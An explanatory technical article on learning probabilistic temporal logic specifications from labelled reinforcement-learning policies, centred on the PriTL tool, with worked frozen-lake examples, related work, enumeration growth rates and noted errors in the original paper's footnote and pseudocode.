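# Learning probabilistic temporal logic specifications from examples to explain reinforcement-learning policies

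## Policies, Markov chains and probabilistic temporal logic

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for the outcomes its designers want. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation. A policy can be a table with a row for every situation or a neural network with many numerical weights, and neither helps much when a person has to decide whether the agent is fit to use. That person would rather have a short statement of what the agent does over time, for instance that it avoids holes with probability above 0.76. The statement should also be exact enough for a computer to check against the policy.

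Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements of this kind. Engineers have traditionally written the formulas by hand, which is slow and error-prone and requires a detailed understanding of the system. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) automates the task for systems that involve chance. Its tool, PriTL, takes policies labelled good or bad and searches for a short formula that the good ones satisfy and the bad ones do not. PriTL produced the statement about holes, written P>0.76[G ¬h], from agents crossing a slippery frozen lake. Reading the formula correctly requires knowing what the 0.76 is a probability of, which depends on the underlying model.

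### The environment and the policy

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions. For every state s and action c, it gives the probability P(s, c, s′) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the frozen lake that Roy and colleagues use, the states are the cells of an 8 × 8 grid and the actions are directions of movement. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and otherwise slides to one side.

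The model also needs labels that show which propositions, or basic facts, are true in each state. The frozen lake has three propositions, where a and b are each true at one of two camps and h is true in a hole. Formulas are built from these propositions, so the choice of propositions limits what a formula can describe. For example, no formula over a, b and h can describe an agent's habit of skirting the edge of a hole, because no proposition marks the edge.

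A much smaller lake will do for working things out by hand. The three-state example has a start state, a camp where a is true, and a hole where h is true. Neither proposition is true at the start. The agent has two actions there, a risky step and a cautious one, with these probabilities:

| Action at the start | Stays at the start | Reaches camp a | Falls into hole h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky step | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
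| Cautious step | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Once in the camp or the hole, the agent never leaves. The risky policy takes the risky step every time it is at the start, and the cautious policy takes the cautious step every time. (Papers on formal verification often write "strategy" for policy, and some write "adversary" or "scheduler". The meaning is the same.)

### The Markov chain that a policy induces

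An MDP on its own does not determine how likely the agent is to reach the camp, because it leaves the actions open, as Makarova and Abbas (2025) point out in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It determines only the highest and lowest probability over all policies. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability for each transition between them. If the policy π picks one action π(s) in each state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). If the policy picks its action at random, the transition probability is the average of P(s, c, s′) over the actions c, weighted by how often the policy picks each action in s.

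In the three-state example, the two rows of the table are the two chains. The construction is no harder in principle for a neural network. It requires the network's choice of action in each state, but no understanding of the weights. It also requires the probabilities P, and therefore a full model of the environment.

Both example policies depend only on the current state, but some tasks require memory. Roy and colleagues introduce their method with a small office world in which the agent should fetch coffee and then bring it to the office. At a spot between the two, the right direction depends on whether the agent already has the coffee. In general, a policy may depend on the whole history so far. This complicates the induced chain, which then needs a separate state for each of the infinitely many possible histories.

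Limiting the policy's memory makes the chain finite again. In their tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a finite-memory policy as one with a finite set of memory values, a fixed rule for updating the value after each step, and a choice of action that depends only on the value and the current state. If two histories end in the same state with the same memory value, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions follow the same probabilities from then on, so one state of the chain can represent both histories. The chain therefore needs at most one state for each pair of a memory value and an MDP state.

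The policy that takes one risky step and is cautious afterwards has two memory values, "first move" and "later". Its chain has four states: the start on the first move, the start later on, the camp and the hole. A policy that took the risky step on every square-numbered move (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) would have no finite chain, because the agent would have to keep count without limit. Roy and colleagues exclude such policies, but this loses little because a finite-memory policy can do as well as any other on a goal written in the logic described next.

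### Linear temporal logic

A run of a Markov chain is an infinite sequence of states, and an agent that has finished its task repeats its last state forever. Replacing each state in a run with the set of propositions true there gives a trace. One trace of the risky policy is { }, { }, {a}, {a}, {a}, …, in which the agent stays where it is on the first move, reaches the camp on the second and remains there.

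Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single traces. It goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, who wanted a way to prove things about programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so cannot be judged by their final output. He used two operators, F and G, and read them as "It will be that p" and "Henceforth always p". The version in use today also has X and U:

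| Formula | Reading | When it holds on a trace |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ holds at the second position |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at some position, the first included |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at every position |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some position, and φ holds at every position before it |

Here φ and ψ can be any LTL formulas, and "φ holds at a position" means that φ is true of the rest of the trace, starting from that position. A bare proposition concerns only the first position, so on the trace above the formula a is false and F a is true. The full grammar is short:

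φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p is a proposition and ¬, ∨ and ∧ are "not", "or" and "and". F and G are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ, which amounts to "φ never fails".

U requires its second formula to be true at some point, so an agent that stays in a safe place for ever without reaching the camp does not satisfy ¬h U a. U does not constrain what happens after the second formula first becomes true. An agent that reaches the camp, leaves it and then falls into a hole satisfies ¬h U a but violates G ¬h.

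Much of the logic's usefulness comes from putting one operator inside another. F a ∧ F b holds if the agent visits both camps in either order, while F(a ∧ F b) requires it to visit a and then, at the same time or later, b. G F a means that at every point the agent will still visit a in the future, so it keeps coming back, while F G a means that from some point on it stays at a. An agent that keeps walking back and forth between the two camps satisfies G F a but not F G a. Pnueli was mainly interested in the pattern G(p → F q), where the arrow means "if … then", so that whenever a request p comes in, the system eventually grants it (q).

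LTL can express deadlines, but only clumsily. F a is true however many moves the agent takes to arrive. Requiring arrival within two moves takes a longer formula, a ∨ X a ∨ X X a, which grows with the deadline.

### From one trace to the whole chain

A trace either satisfies an LTL formula or does not, but a policy acting in an uncertain environment produces many different traces, and usually only some of them satisfy the formula. A single run therefore can't show whether a policy is careful or careless. The cautious policy sometimes falls into the hole, which violates G ¬h for that run, and the risky policy reaches the camp safely on most of its runs. For this reason, Roy and colleagues hold that a formula about individual trajectories is not enough for a probabilistic system, and that the formula should describe the Markov chain instead.

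A Markov chain connects the two levels by giving probabilities to sets of traces, so that, as Bustan, Rubin and Vardi (2004) put it, "the notion of correctness now becomes probabilistic". The probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence. Under the risky policy, for example, a run begins start, start, camp with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For every LTL formula, these probabilities determine the probability of the set of runs that satisfy it, which is the formula's satisfaction probability.

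In the three-state example it can be worked out on paper. Let x be the probability of F a from the start under the risky policy. With probability 0.4 the first move ends in the camp and the formula is satisfied. With probability 0.1 it ends in the hole, from which the agent never reaches the camp. With probability 0.5 the agent is back where it began, and its chance is x again. So

x = 0.4 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

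Under the cautious policy, the same reasoning gives x = 0.29 + 0.7x, so x = 0.29 / 0.30, or about 0.967. PriTL relies on probabilistic model checking, a numerical procedure that does the equivalent for larger chains and more complicated formulas.

The probability of G ¬h is easier to compute from the probability of its negation, F h. Under the risky policy, F h has probability 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so G ¬h has probability 0.8. Under the cautious policy, F h has probability 0.01 / 0.30, or about 0.033, so G ¬h has probability of about 0.967. These values for G ¬h are the same as those for F a because an agent that leaves the start can only go to the camp or the hole. They would differ if the environment had a third action, waiting, that always kept the agent at the start. A policy that always waits would satisfy G ¬h with probability 1 and F a with probability 0.

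Even without the waiting action, the two formulas differ on one trace, in which the agent stays at the start forever. This trace satisfies G ¬h and violates F a. It is a path of both chains because each step has positive probability, 0.5 under the risky policy and 0.7 under the cautious one. Its total probability is still zero under both policies, because it cannot exceed the probability of staying for n moves, for any n. That probability is 0.5ⁿ under the risky policy and 0.7ⁿ under the cautious one, and both tend to zero as n grows.

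A formula can have probability zero even though some trace satisfies it. In both chains, G(¬a ∧ ¬h) has probability zero, but one trace satisfies it. Its negation, F a ∨ F h, has probability 1, but the same trace violates it. The difference hardly matters to a reviewer, who will never see that trace. It does matter in proofs, and Roy and colleagues treat "probability zero" and "no trace satisfies it" as equivalent when they justify one of the rules PriTL uses to discard formulas.

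### Putting a bound on the probability

A formula in probabilistic LTL (PLTL) sets a bound on the probability that a run of a Markov chain satisfies an LTL formula, so it is either true or false of a given chain. Roy and colleagues credit the logic to Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*. A PLTL formula has the form P⋈p[φ], where φ is an LTL formula, p is a number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ is one of <, >, ≤ and ≥. A chain satisfies the formula if the probability of φ, starting from the initial state, meets the bound. For example, P>0.76[G ¬h] means that a run has a more than 76% probability of never entering a hole. This probability applies to the whole run, not to each step, and is not a measure of confidence in the policy.

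In the three-state example, the cautious policy satisfies P>0.9[G ¬h] and the risky policy does not. Any threshold from 0.8 up to just under 0.967 would also separate the two policies. Makarova and Abbas reply to the complaint that such numbers look arbitrary by arguing that in engineering they often come from component failure rates and from a wider case for what level of risk is acceptable. That defence applies to thresholds set by a designer, but PriTL computes its thresholds from the example policies, so they don't reflect a judgement about acceptable risk.

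Negation works differently for traces and for chains. Every trace satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ, so a bound on the probability of one gives a bound on the probability of the other. For example, P<0.1[F h], a less than 10% chance of ever falling in, is equivalent to P>0.9[G ¬h]. But a chain can fail both P>0.9[φ] and P>0.9[¬φ]. The risky policy fails both when φ is F a, because F a has probability 0.8 and its negation has probability 0.2.

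Roy and colleagues work with a slightly larger language, PLTL+, which joins PLTL formulas by "and" and "or":

Φ ::= P⋈p[φ] | Φ ∨ Φ | Φ ∧ Φ

There is no need for a "not" at this level, because the negation of P>p[φ] is just P≤p[φ].

Moving a connective from inside the brackets to outside can change a formula's meaning. Under the risky policy, P>0.9[F a ∨ F h] is true, since the agent ends up in one place or the other with probability 1, but P>0.9[F a] ∨ P>0.9[F h] is false, since neither outcome has probability above 0.9. The difference is easier to miss with "and". For the office world, Roy and colleagues give P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9[G ¬decoration] as a possible formula, and describe it as a high probability of delivering the coffee while avoiding the decoration. Strictly, the formula bounds the two probabilities separately. Up to a tenth of runs could fail to deliver the coffee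 and a different tenth could hit the decoration, so the formula guarantees only a probability of 0.8 for doing both. Guaranteeing 0.9 for both together would require P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration].

A closely related logic, PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), comes up often in work on policies, and Makarova and Abbas use it. It allows only one temporal operator inside each P, so it cannot directly bound the probability of a sequence such as F(a ∧ F b). Nesting a second P inside the first expresses the probability of reaching a state from which b is likely enough, which is a different property. Unlike LTL in the form above, PCTL has operators with a step limit.

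A formula may also be true more because of the environment than because of the policy. Forejt and colleagues count an MDP as satisfying a probabilistic formula when every policy does. In the three-state example, the lowest probability of reaching the camp (F a) under any policy is 0.8, from the risky policy, and the highest is 0.967, from the cautious one. P>0.75[F a] is therefore true of any agent on this lake, trained or not. A formula is informative about a policy when some other policy in the same environment would make it false.

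## The learning problem

Whether a formula is informative depends on which policies make it false, so Roy and colleagues define the learning problem with both positive and negative examples. The user supplies a set P of Markov chains that behave as desired and a set N of chains that do not. In reinforcement learning, each chain comes from fixing one policy in the environment. The user also supplies a size bound K and the propositions that formulas may mention. A PLTL+ formula is consistent with the examples if every chain in P satisfies it and no chain in N does. The task is to find a smallest consistent formula of size at most K.

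A consistent specification must fit every example, so one mislabelled policy can change the answer or leave the problem with no solution. The problem is also passive, meaning the program works from a fixed set of examples and cannot request more.

The size of a formula is the number of its operators (F, G, X, U, ∧ and ∨) plus the number of its literals. A literal is a proposition or its negation, and each literal counts as one. F(p ∧ F ¬q) has two F's, one ∧ and the literals p and ¬q, so its size is 5. Its nesting depth is 2, because one F is inside the other and ∧ adds no depth. The P and its threshold do not count towards size, so P>0.76[G ¬h] has size 2.

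In the office world, the floor near the coffee station is slippery. The agent completes its task under the positive policy and fails under the negative ones. The formula already given for this task, P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9[G ¬decoration], has size 8 and depth 2.

The problem as stated can have a much worse answer, though. Roy and colleagues give an example in which the agent reaches the office with probability 0.94 under the positive policy and with probabilities 1.0 and 0.95 under two negative ones, because the good policy takes a slightly longer slippery route. The formula P>0.055[G ¬office], which means a more than 5.5% chance of never reaching the office, is then true of the positive chain and false of both negative chains. It is preferred to the intended formula because it is smaller, with size 2, but it describes only a minor drawback of the good policy. PriTL guards against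 such answers by ignoring differences in probability below a set tolerance.

### Formulas from labelled traces

The problem developed from an older one about single traces. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, wanted to help engineers understand why some runs of a complex system go wrong. Their method takes a finite set of positive traces and a finite set of negative ones, and finds a smallest LTL formula that holds on every positive trace and on no negative one. Each trace must consist of a finite beginning followed by a finite block that repeats forever, so that a computer can store it.

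One algorithm for learning linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas from examples tries the sizes n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, it writes a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of size n fits the examples. It passes this propositional formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for such solutions, and stops at the first n for which the solver finds one. Earlier methods required the user to provide templates or covered only restricted kinds of formula.

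Which formula is smallest depends on how one measures size. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas, so a subformula that occurs twice counts only once. The formula F(p ∧ F ¬q) has size 6 under this measure, because q and ¬q count separately.

Neider and Gavran's search always ends because a consistent formula always exists. For any pair of one positive and one negative trace, a formula with enough X ("next") operators can describe the positive trace at the first position where the two differ. Joining the formulas for all the pairs with "and" and "or" gives a formula that fits every example. Neider and Gavran call this overfitting because the formula only lists differences between the traces, and this is one reason they look for a smallest formula instead.

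The guarantee depends on no trace being both positive and negative. Later work has mostly addressed the same problem. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) poses it for finite traces, and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) extends it to traces that faulty sensors may have recorded wrongly.

### Why labelling traces by policy fails

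Policies in an uncertain environment break that assumption. Suppose a reviewer runs the cautious policy on the three-state lake several times and labels the traces positive, then runs the risky policy and labels its traces negative. The trace { }, {a}, {a}, …, in which the agent reaches the camp on its first move, has probability 0.29 under the cautious policy and 0.4 under the risky one. With ten runs of each policy, the chance that this trace appears in both groups is about 96%. If it does, no LTL formula is consistent with the examples, because every formula is either true or false of that trace.

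Collecting different runs does not solve the problem, since every trace that one policy can produce is also possible under the other. If a small sample happens to contain no shared trace, a learner will find a formula, but the formula will reflect chance in the sampling. For example, if the only cautious run reached the camp on the second move and the only risky run reached it on the first, X ¬a would separate them.

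Tolerating some errors doesn't help much either. If half of the runs came from each policy, the best possible rule for guessing the policy from a single run would be right only about 64% of the time.

The policies differ in how often they produce each kind of trace, so the labels have to apply to whole Markov chains. Roy and colleagues compute the probabilities from the chains, though a program could also estimate them from many traces of each policy.

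### What the size bound does

With Markov chains, a consistent formula may not exist. Two policies can differ in ways the propositions do not capture, such as the route they take across empty ice. If their chains give the same probability to every set of traces, every PLTL+ formula is true of both or false of both. If one chain is positive and the other negative, no formula separates them, and a search through ever larger formulas would never end. The size bound K ensures that the search ends, because a finite set of propositions yields only finitely many LTL formulas up to a given size.

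In all other cases a consistent formula of some size exists, and it can be built in the same way as for traces. If a positive and a negative chain differ in the probability of any set of traces, they also differ in the probability of some finite beginning of a trace. A formula with X's can describe that beginning, and a threshold between the two probabilities then separates the two chains. Combining the formulas for all pairs with "and" and "or", as before, would give a formula as long and unhelpful as the one for traces. Roy and colleagues therefore also use K to keep the formula short and prevent overfitting. But K does not rule out a short formula that picks out an incidental difference, as in the office world.

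### More than one smallest formula

Several formulas of the same size can be consistent. Let the cautious policy on the three-state lake be the positive example and the risky policy the negative one. No formula of size 1 separates them, since a literal concerns only the first position and both policies begin in the same state. At size 2, four LTL formulas are more probable under the cautious policy:

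| LTL formula | Cautious policy | Risky policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a | 0.967 | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| G ¬h | 0.967 | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| X ¬a | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| X ¬h | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Each of the four becomes a consistent PLTL formula once a threshold is set between its two probabilities, but they would give a reader very different impressions of the good policy. G ¬h describes it as the one that stays out of the hole, and X ¬a as the one that is slower to reach the camp. PriTL chooses the formula with the largest gap between the two probabilities and returns all tied formulas, so here it would return both F a and G ¬h.

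Adding examples rules out some candidate formulas, but without a limit on formula size, it may never leave just one. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) show that for most fragments of LTL over finite traces, no finite set of examples singles out one formula. In their example, any finite set of labelled traces that fits F p also fits the finite disjunction p ∨ X p ∨ X X p ∨ … with a late enough deadline.

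A size limit leaves finitely many formulas that could fit the examples, and Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, let a person choose between them. Their program keeps a list of the formulas that fit the labels so far, finds a trace on which two of them disagree, and has a teacher label it. In one run, the intended rule was that a robot delivers each object it picks up before picking up another. Another formula required only that a delivery come at some point after each pickup. The trace pickup, pickup, delivery satisfies this weaker formula but violates the intended rule, so the weaker formula was eliminated when the teacher rejected the trace.

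With a simulated teacher and 36 target formulas, the program identified every target when it compared all the rival formulas. It started with ten labelled traces and asked fewer than seven questions on average. These results are for LTL on finite traces. For PLTL+, the equivalent question would be whether a whole Markov chain is acceptable, which a person would find much harder to judge than a single run.

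### How hard the search is

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, study a yes-or-no version of the problem: given positive examples, negative examples and a bound B, is there a separating formula of size at most B? They consider three logics, each with its own kind of example:

- For LTL, an example is a single trace of the kind that Neider and Gavran use.
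- For CTL (computation tree logic), which can state what holds on some or all of the branching futures from a state, it is a graph of states and possible transitions, without probabilities.
- For ATL (alternating-time temporal logic), which can state what a group of agents is able to bring about, it is a game played on such a graph.

If formulas may contain any number of binary operators, such as ∧, ∨ or U, the question is NP-complete for all three logics. A computer can check a proposed formula quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems that have no known fast method.

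The proof for "or" uses one of those problems, hitting set. An example is deciding whether one can choose two numbers so that each of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4} contains at least one of them. Bordais and colleagues turn each set into a positive example with a single state that repeats forever, where the proposition a₁ is true if the set contains 1, a₂ if it contains 2, and so on. In the negative example, none of these propositions is true. The formula a₁ ∨ a₄ separates the positive examples from the negative one, so 1 and 4 solve the hitting set problem. Time plays no part in this construction, so the difficulty lies in choosing which few propositions to mention.

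When the number of binary operators is bounded and U and related operators are not allowed, a fast method exists for every case of the LTL problem. Under the same restrictions, the difficulty for CTL and ATL depends on which of X, F and G are available and, for ATL, on the number of agents.

None of these results is about PLTL+ or Markov chains with real uncertainty, but the hardness carries over. A repeating state is a Markov chain in which the only transition has probability 1, and P>0.5[a₁ ∨ a₄] separates the examples just as a₁ ∨ a₄ does. NP-completeness also requires that a proposed formula can be checked quickly, and this does not carry over automatically. Bordais and colleagues rely on fast checking methods for their three kinds of example, whereas checking a PLTL+ formula requires computing the probability of an LTL formula in a Markov chain.

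### Labelled states instead of labelled policies

Before PriTL, *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presented Learn-pCTL, a program that learns probabilistic formulas from states that an expert labels safe or unsafe. The program also takes an MDP model of the environment, a probability threshold α, a number of steps k and a maximum formula length. It looks for formulas that hold in every safe state and in no unsafe one. The environment is relational, so a state is a list of facts about objects, such as "b is on c", and formulas can contain variables standing for objects.

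The formulas belong to a small part of PCTL and take one of two forms, P≥α[F≤k φ] or P≥α[G≤k φ]. The first requires φ to hold at some point within k steps with probability at least α, and the second requires φ to hold throughout k steps with at least that probability. φ is a list of facts joined by "and". The language has no "or", and without nesting it cannot express a sequence such as fetching coffee and then delivering it. The user has to choose α and k in advance, while PriTL infers its thresholds from the examples.

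In the unknown-policy mode, one of Learn-pCTL's two modes, a state satisfies a formula if at least one policy reaches the required probability from that state. A formula learned this way describes what is achievable in the environment, so it may hold in a state from which the agent in use would do badly.

The known-policy mode is closer to PriTL. It fixes the policy before checking any formulas, which leaves one action per state, so the result is equivalent to a Markov chain. The policy must be deterministic and memoryless. Rens and colleagues give the algorithm for this mode but no experiments. They illustrate it with a warehouse robot that avoids crashing for ten minutes with probability 0.5, and with probability 0.7 after an engineer changes its policy. Since α is an input, the engineer would have to run the program with several values of α to discover that improvement.

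Learn-pCTL searches from general formulas to specific ones. It makes a formula more specific by adding a fact, making two variables refer to the same object, replacing a variable with a named object, or changing F to G. None of these steps can make the formula true in additional states, so when a formula fails in a safe state, the program can discard it and every formula it would have built from it. The program returns all the consistent formulas it finds. Rens and colleagues report the most specific ones, whereas PriTL looks for the smallest.

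The test of the unknown-policy mode used a simulated warehouse with six stackable objects: water containers, rubidium containers and separators. Rubidium explodes on contact with water. Moving an object succeeded 90% of the time, and α was 0.9. A hidden target formula replaced the expert.

One target required a rubidium container to be on a separator, and the separator to be on a water container, within three steps. Rens and colleagues tried all six combinations of four or eight safe examples with zero, four or eight unsafe ones. Learn-pCTL found the target in every case, after generating about 250 to 390 candidates on average.

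Another target needed an "or" because it covered either two rubidium containers touching or two water containers touching. Learn-pCTL cannot express this. Given four safe examples and no unsafe ones, it still returned formulas, some as uninformative as "within three steps, some object is on top of another". With eight safe examples and four or eight unsafe ones, it found no consistent formula. Without unsafe examples, a vague formula could fit the data, which hid the language's inability to express the target.

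In a last test, Rens and colleagues checked whether Learn-pCTL could learn formulas with G. For each of two target formulas, they computed the states that satisfied it, labelled them safe and supplied no unsafe states. Learn-pCTL returned a G formula each time, though not exactly the target. Rens and colleagues describe all these experiments as a proof of concept and report no running times.

The more recent *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) solves the reverse problem, although its title suggests the same one. Its algorithm takes an MDP and an existing formula, written in another fragment of PCTL, and produces a policy that satisfies the formula. It uses no labelled examples.

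### PriTL in outline

PriTL repeats three stages for each formula size, starting from 1. It first generates LTL formulas, building larger ones from smaller ones. It then computes each formula's satisfaction probability in every positive and negative chain. If the lowest probability among the positive chains exceeds the highest among the negative ones by more than the tolerance, PriTL sets a threshold between the two to get a consistent formula. Otherwise, it keeps the formula if it might still be useful. Finally, it tries to combine the formulas it kept, each with its own threshold, using "and" and "or".

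On the three-state lake, generating and measuring are enough, because single formulas of size 2 separate the policies. The office-world formula joins two probability bounds with "and", so PriTL could find it only by combining formulas.

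## Generating candidate formulas

PriTL's first stage produces LTL formulas in order of size and leaves the thresholds for later. It writes "not" only in front of a proposition. Every LTL formula can be written this way, but some become longer. For example, the negation of a U b becomes G ¬b ∨ (¬b U (¬a ∧ ¬b)), which has size 8, while a U b has size 3.

### Building larger formulas from smaller ones

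The enumeration starts from the literals, which are the formulas of size 1. To build the formulas of size n + 1, it does two things:

- It puts X, F or G in front of each formula of size n.
- It joins pairs of smaller formulas with U, ∧ or ∨, choosing pairs whose sizes add up to n, since the operator itself adds 1.

The program groups formulas of each size by nesting depth. X, F, G and U each add one level to the depth of their deepest operand. The program never builds a formula deeper than a chosen limit D. Roy and colleagues argue for the limit because readers find formulas deeper than 3 hard to interpret and such formulas are rare among the patterns that engineers commonly use. They set D to 2 in their experiments, so PriTL cannot find the usual formula for visiting three places in order, F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), which has depth 3.

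On the frozen lake, the three propositions a, b and h give these counts before any pruning:

| Size | How the formulas arise | Example | Number | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literals | ¬h | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | X, F or G before a literal | G ¬h | 3 × 6 = 18 | 24 |
| 3 | X, F or G before a formula of size 2 | F G a | 3 × 18 = 54 | |
| 3 | U, ∧ or ∨ between two literals | ¬h U a | 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 | 186 |

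The totals of 24 and 186 match those published with PriTL's frozen-lake results.

### How fast the number grows

Suppose a logic has u operators that take one operand, b operators that take two, and l literals. If aₙ is the number of formulas of size n, then a₁ = l and

aₙ₊₁ = u·aₙ + b·(a₁aₙ₋₁ + a₂aₙ₋₂ + … + aₙ₋₁a₁).

The standard way to get a growth rate out of such a rule is to treat the counts as the coefficients of a power series, A(z) = a₁z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …. The rule then becomes a quadratic equation,

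A = lz + uzA + bzA²,

and its solution contains the square root of (1 − uz)² − 4blz². As z increases from zero, this expression first reaches zero at z = 1/(u + 2√(bl)), and beyond that point the series has no finite sum. The coefficients of a series that breaks down at z = 1/r grow like rⁿ, apart from a factor that changes more slowly (here n^(−3/2)). The growth rate is therefore

r = u + 2√(bl).

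With the unary operators X, F and G, the binary operators U, ∧ and ∨, and six literals, the growth rate r is 3 + 2√18, or about 11.5. The ratio between successive counts rises slowly toward this value, from 9.0 between sizes 4 and 5 to 9.9 between sizes 9 and 10. At size 10, the bound used in the frozen-lake experiments, there are about 763 million formulas. Limiting the depth to 2 lowers the growth rate only to about 9.5.

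The rate also rises with the number of propositions the user supplies, from about 7.9 with one to about 18.5 with ten, so the search requires more computation at every size with each extra proposition.

A footnote by Roy and colleagues says the number of formulas grows at a rate of 7, regardless of the number of propositions. The same expression appears in Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, which deals with a logic without U. The derivation gives a rate of 7 for the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨ with the two literals of a single proposition, since 3 + 2√(2 × 2) = 7. This rate is far too low for the frozen lake, where the footnote's expression gives about 9.4 million formulas at size 10, roughly one eightieth of the actual number. The algorithm doesn't use this figure, so the error affects only a reader's idea of how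 far the search can go.

### Two pruning rules

Many of these formulas are equivalent. For example, F F a means the same as F a, and a ∧ a means the same as a. Keeping duplicates would slow PriTL down, because it would have to compute the probability of each one in every chain and then build larger formulas from it. PriTL therefore applies two rules before it keeps a formula.

Temporal simplification compares a formula's outermost operators with a list of known equivalences. The program discards F F p because it is equivalent to the shorter F p. F X p and X F p are equivalent and have the same size, so the program keeps only one of them. Together with the corresponding rules for G, these equivalences remove 24 of the 54 formulas that apply two operators to a literal. Each check takes a fixed amount of time, regardless of the formula's length.

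When an operator joins two formulas, Boolean simplification discards the result if the operands are equivalent, as in a ∧ a, or if one is the negation of the other, as in a ∧ ¬a, which is never true. The program first compares the operands symbol by symbol, which takes time proportional to their length. This misses operands that are written differently but mean the same, so the program then tests whether they are logically equivalent. In the worst case, the second test takes time doubly exponential in the size of the formula. PriTL runs it using Spot, a software library for temporal logic, and it is quick for formulas of the sizes used here. In the frozen-lake task with the longest answer, all of the generating and pruning took 0.05 seconds out of about 24.

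Neither rule depends on the example policies. PriTL also prunes formulas using the probabilities it computes, so the number it measures varies between tasks. In three tasks that each had 186 formulas up to size 3, it measured 110, 112 and 50 of them.

### Does the enumeration miss anything?

Roy and colleagues state a completeness lemma that, for every LTL formula up to a given size and of depth at most D, the enumeration generates a formula that is true on exactly the same traces. They argue by induction on size. If the enumeration has already produced a formula for every meaning expressible at smaller sizes, applying every operator to every suitable formula or pair of formulas yields every meaning at the next size, and the pruning rules discard only duplicates. Strictly, the rules also discard formulas that are true on every trace or on none, but those have the same probability in every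 chain and so can't separate one chain from another. The lemma covers only the enumeration, before PriTL prunes by probability.

The pseudocode printed with the lemma, however, misses U formulas whose right operand is deeper than the left. To build a U formula of depth d, it takes a left operand of depth exactly d − 1 and a right operand of any depth below d. It treats ∧ and ∨ in a similar way, which is harmless because, unlike with U, swapping their operands doesn't change the meaning.

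As printed, the procedure therefore never generates formulas of the form a U G b, such as ¬h U G a, which requires the agent to stay out of holes until it has settled at the camp permanently. This formula has size 4 and depth 2, well within the limits, and no other formula of size 4 or less has the same meaning. The lemma is therefore false for the printed pseudocode, and the published conference version has the same condition.

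This error is probably in the written pseudocode and not in the program itself. For the task whose answer has size 5, Roy and colleagues report a total of 7,314 formulas. Following their pseudocode literally, with D = 2 and no pruning, gives 6,990. Changing it only to let either operand of U be the deeper one gives exactly 7,314, so the reported total includes the formulas that the pseudocode leaves out. Requiring the deeper of the two operands to have depth d − 1 corrects the pseudocode.

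### SAT encodings

Neider and Gavran introduced a SAT method for single traces that searches for a formula without enumerating candidates. It represents an unknown formula of size n as a diagram with nodes numbered 1 to n, and uses true-or-false variables to encode which operator or proposition is at each node and which nodes are its operands. Roy and Huang, who built both a SAT search and an enumeration for their active learner, add a variable for whether the part of the formula at each node holds at each position of each example trace. Constraints link these variables. For example, if node 5 is an ∧ of nodes 3 and 4, it holds at a position exactly when both of them do. The SAT solver then looks for values that make the top node true at the start of every positive trace and false at the start of every negative one.

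The truth of a formula on a trace is determined by the truth of its parts, but the probability of a formula in a Markov chain is not determined by the probabilities of its parts. For example, in a chain that models repeated tosses of a fair coin, "the next toss is heads" and "the next toss is tails" both have probability 0.5 from every state. However, "the next toss is heads and the next toss is heads" has probability 0.5, while "the next toss is tails and the next toss is heads" has probability 0. An encoding that stored one probability per node and state could not distinguish these cases. PriTL avoids this problem by generating complete formulas and computing the probability of each one separately.

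### Faster enumeration on traces

Learners that work on traces can also enumerate formulas much faster than PriTL, for the same reason. They store each formula as a row of bits, one for each position of each trace. On the four-step trace { }, {a}, {a}, { }, the proposition a has the row 0110. Shifting it one place to the left gives the row for X a, 1100, and F a has the row 1110. The learner can evaluate a new formula with a few such operations on rows already in memory. If two formulas have identical rows on all the examples, the learner keeps only one, even if the two would differ on other traces. Comparing rows takes almost no computation and merges far more formulas than merging only logically equivalent ones would. PriTL can't simply do the same with probabilities because, as the coin example shows, two formulas with identical values in every state may still behave differently inside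 a larger formula.

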